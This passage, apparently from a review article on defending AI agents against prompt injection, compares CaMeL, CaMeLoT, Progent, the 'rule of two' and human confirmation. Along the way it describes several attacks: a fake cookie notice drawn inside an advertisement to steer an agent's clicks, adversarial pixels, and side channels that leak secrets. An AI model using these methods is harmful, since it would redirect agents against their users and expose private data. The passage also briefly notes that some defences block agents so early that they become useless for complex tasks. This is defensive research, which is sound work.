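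The seven-point loss probably understates the loss in ordinary use, because in most AgentDojo tasks the user's request contains everything the planner needs. An agent that has to follow a project's configuration file or work through an online to-do list can't plan until it has read the file or list. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark of such tasks and tested eight defences on it. None was secure, useful and fast at once. Defences that controlled the agent's actions cost up to three times as much to run, or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks.

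Planning ahead is hardest for agents that work by looking at a screen, because they normally decide on each click after seeing the result of the last one. Foerster and colleagues had the planner prepare for every situation it might meet, such as a cookie notice or a page that fails to load. The average plan was 213 lines of code, compared with 52 on AgentDojo, and about half of its steps were fallbacks that never ran. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models it was built on.

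Tags can also spread until they are useless, because the interpreter has to assume that a language model's output depends on all of its input. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that every piece of data may end up with every tag, and then the policies block everything or have to let everything through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests looser rules for some sources, such as documentation with a valid digital signature.

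### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's guarantee is about as strong as that of a certified defence for images, but it covers different things:

| | Randomised smoothing | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks covered | Any change to an image within a stated radius | Any text, of any length, in material that the agent reads |
| What the attacker can't change | The classifier's answer | Which steps the program contains, their order, and the policy check before each tool call |
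| What can still be wrong | The answer, if it was wrong before the attack | The data in each step, the choice between prepared branches, and the text shown to the user |
| Basis | A theorem, with a small chance of error from sampling | The way the interpreter works, without a formal proof |

CaMeL assumes no limit on what an attacker can write, but the model that reads the attacker's text is still as easy to trick as before. If a user asks for a summary of an email, the sender can still make the summary false.

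Foerster and colleagues attacked an agent by influencing which branch of its plan it followed. Their planner had included a branch for cookie notices, so they drew a fake notice inside an advertisement. The model that processed the screen returned the fake notice's position, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site while still following its plan. They also used gradients to alter an advertisement's pixels so that the model returned coordinates chosen by the attacker. Policies help little against these attacks because a click has no fixed meaning for a rule to refer to.

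The guarantee also assumes that the user's request contains no hostile text and that somebody has written the right policies. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that an attacker may trick a user into pasting hostile text into the request. They also describe side channels, which leak information without breaking any rule. For example, if a program loads a web page as many times as a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the visits.

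*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) catches some mistakes before CaMeL's program runs. It translates the program into a mathematical model and checks it against rules about the whole task, for example that an agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the program breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of that path and tries again. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

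### Permissions and confirmation

A protection that takes fewer resources is to give an agent only the permissions its task needs. Progent checks every tool call against explicit rules and can be added to an existing agent. In its developers' tests, it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model and measured a drop from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they adapted to the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time, but they tried only one hand-written template.

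Meta's even simpler "rule of two" allows an agent at most two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out) in any session, unless a human approves. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher quoted in Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), considers the rule helpful but incomplete, because some attacks need only two of the three parts. He also warns that lists of approved commands have made some attacks easier, because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

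Asking a person to approve risky actions restores the check that agents removed, but only if the person reads the request. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 40 times a day and a real attack comes twice a year. The user then sees about 7,300 harmless requests for every hostile one, and will probably have stopped reading them before it arrives. CaMeL's developers list this fatigue among its limitations. Tallam and Miller propose letting an agent read public data freely, asking for a quick confirmation when untrusted data would change the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for payments and outgoing email. This would reduce the number of requests, but neither they nor Willison give figures for how often people approve hostile requests.

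### Whether training can be enough

OpenAI's researchers are the most optimistic about training. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker, which will make the next model more robust. They also write that robustness "remains far from solved". Fogel calls prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem, because a model reads trusted and untrusted text as one sequence. He works for a security company, but researchers who train models draw a similar practical conclusion. Shi and colleagues write that people deploying a model should never rely on its training alone, and Kurakin and colleagues advise adding defences outside the model.

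The main reason for caution is that attackers can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Training can lower all of these rates. A low rate may be good enough for an agent that only drafts text for a person to check, but it is much harder to accept for one that can empty a bank account. A payment tool that refuses unknown recipients works equally well regardless of the attacker's skill.

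System design can't replace training either, since the strictest designs rule out many of the open-ended tasks that people want agents for. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes safer designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Even within CaMeL, the reading model can return the wrong address or make the program take the wrong branch, and a well-trained model should do so less often.
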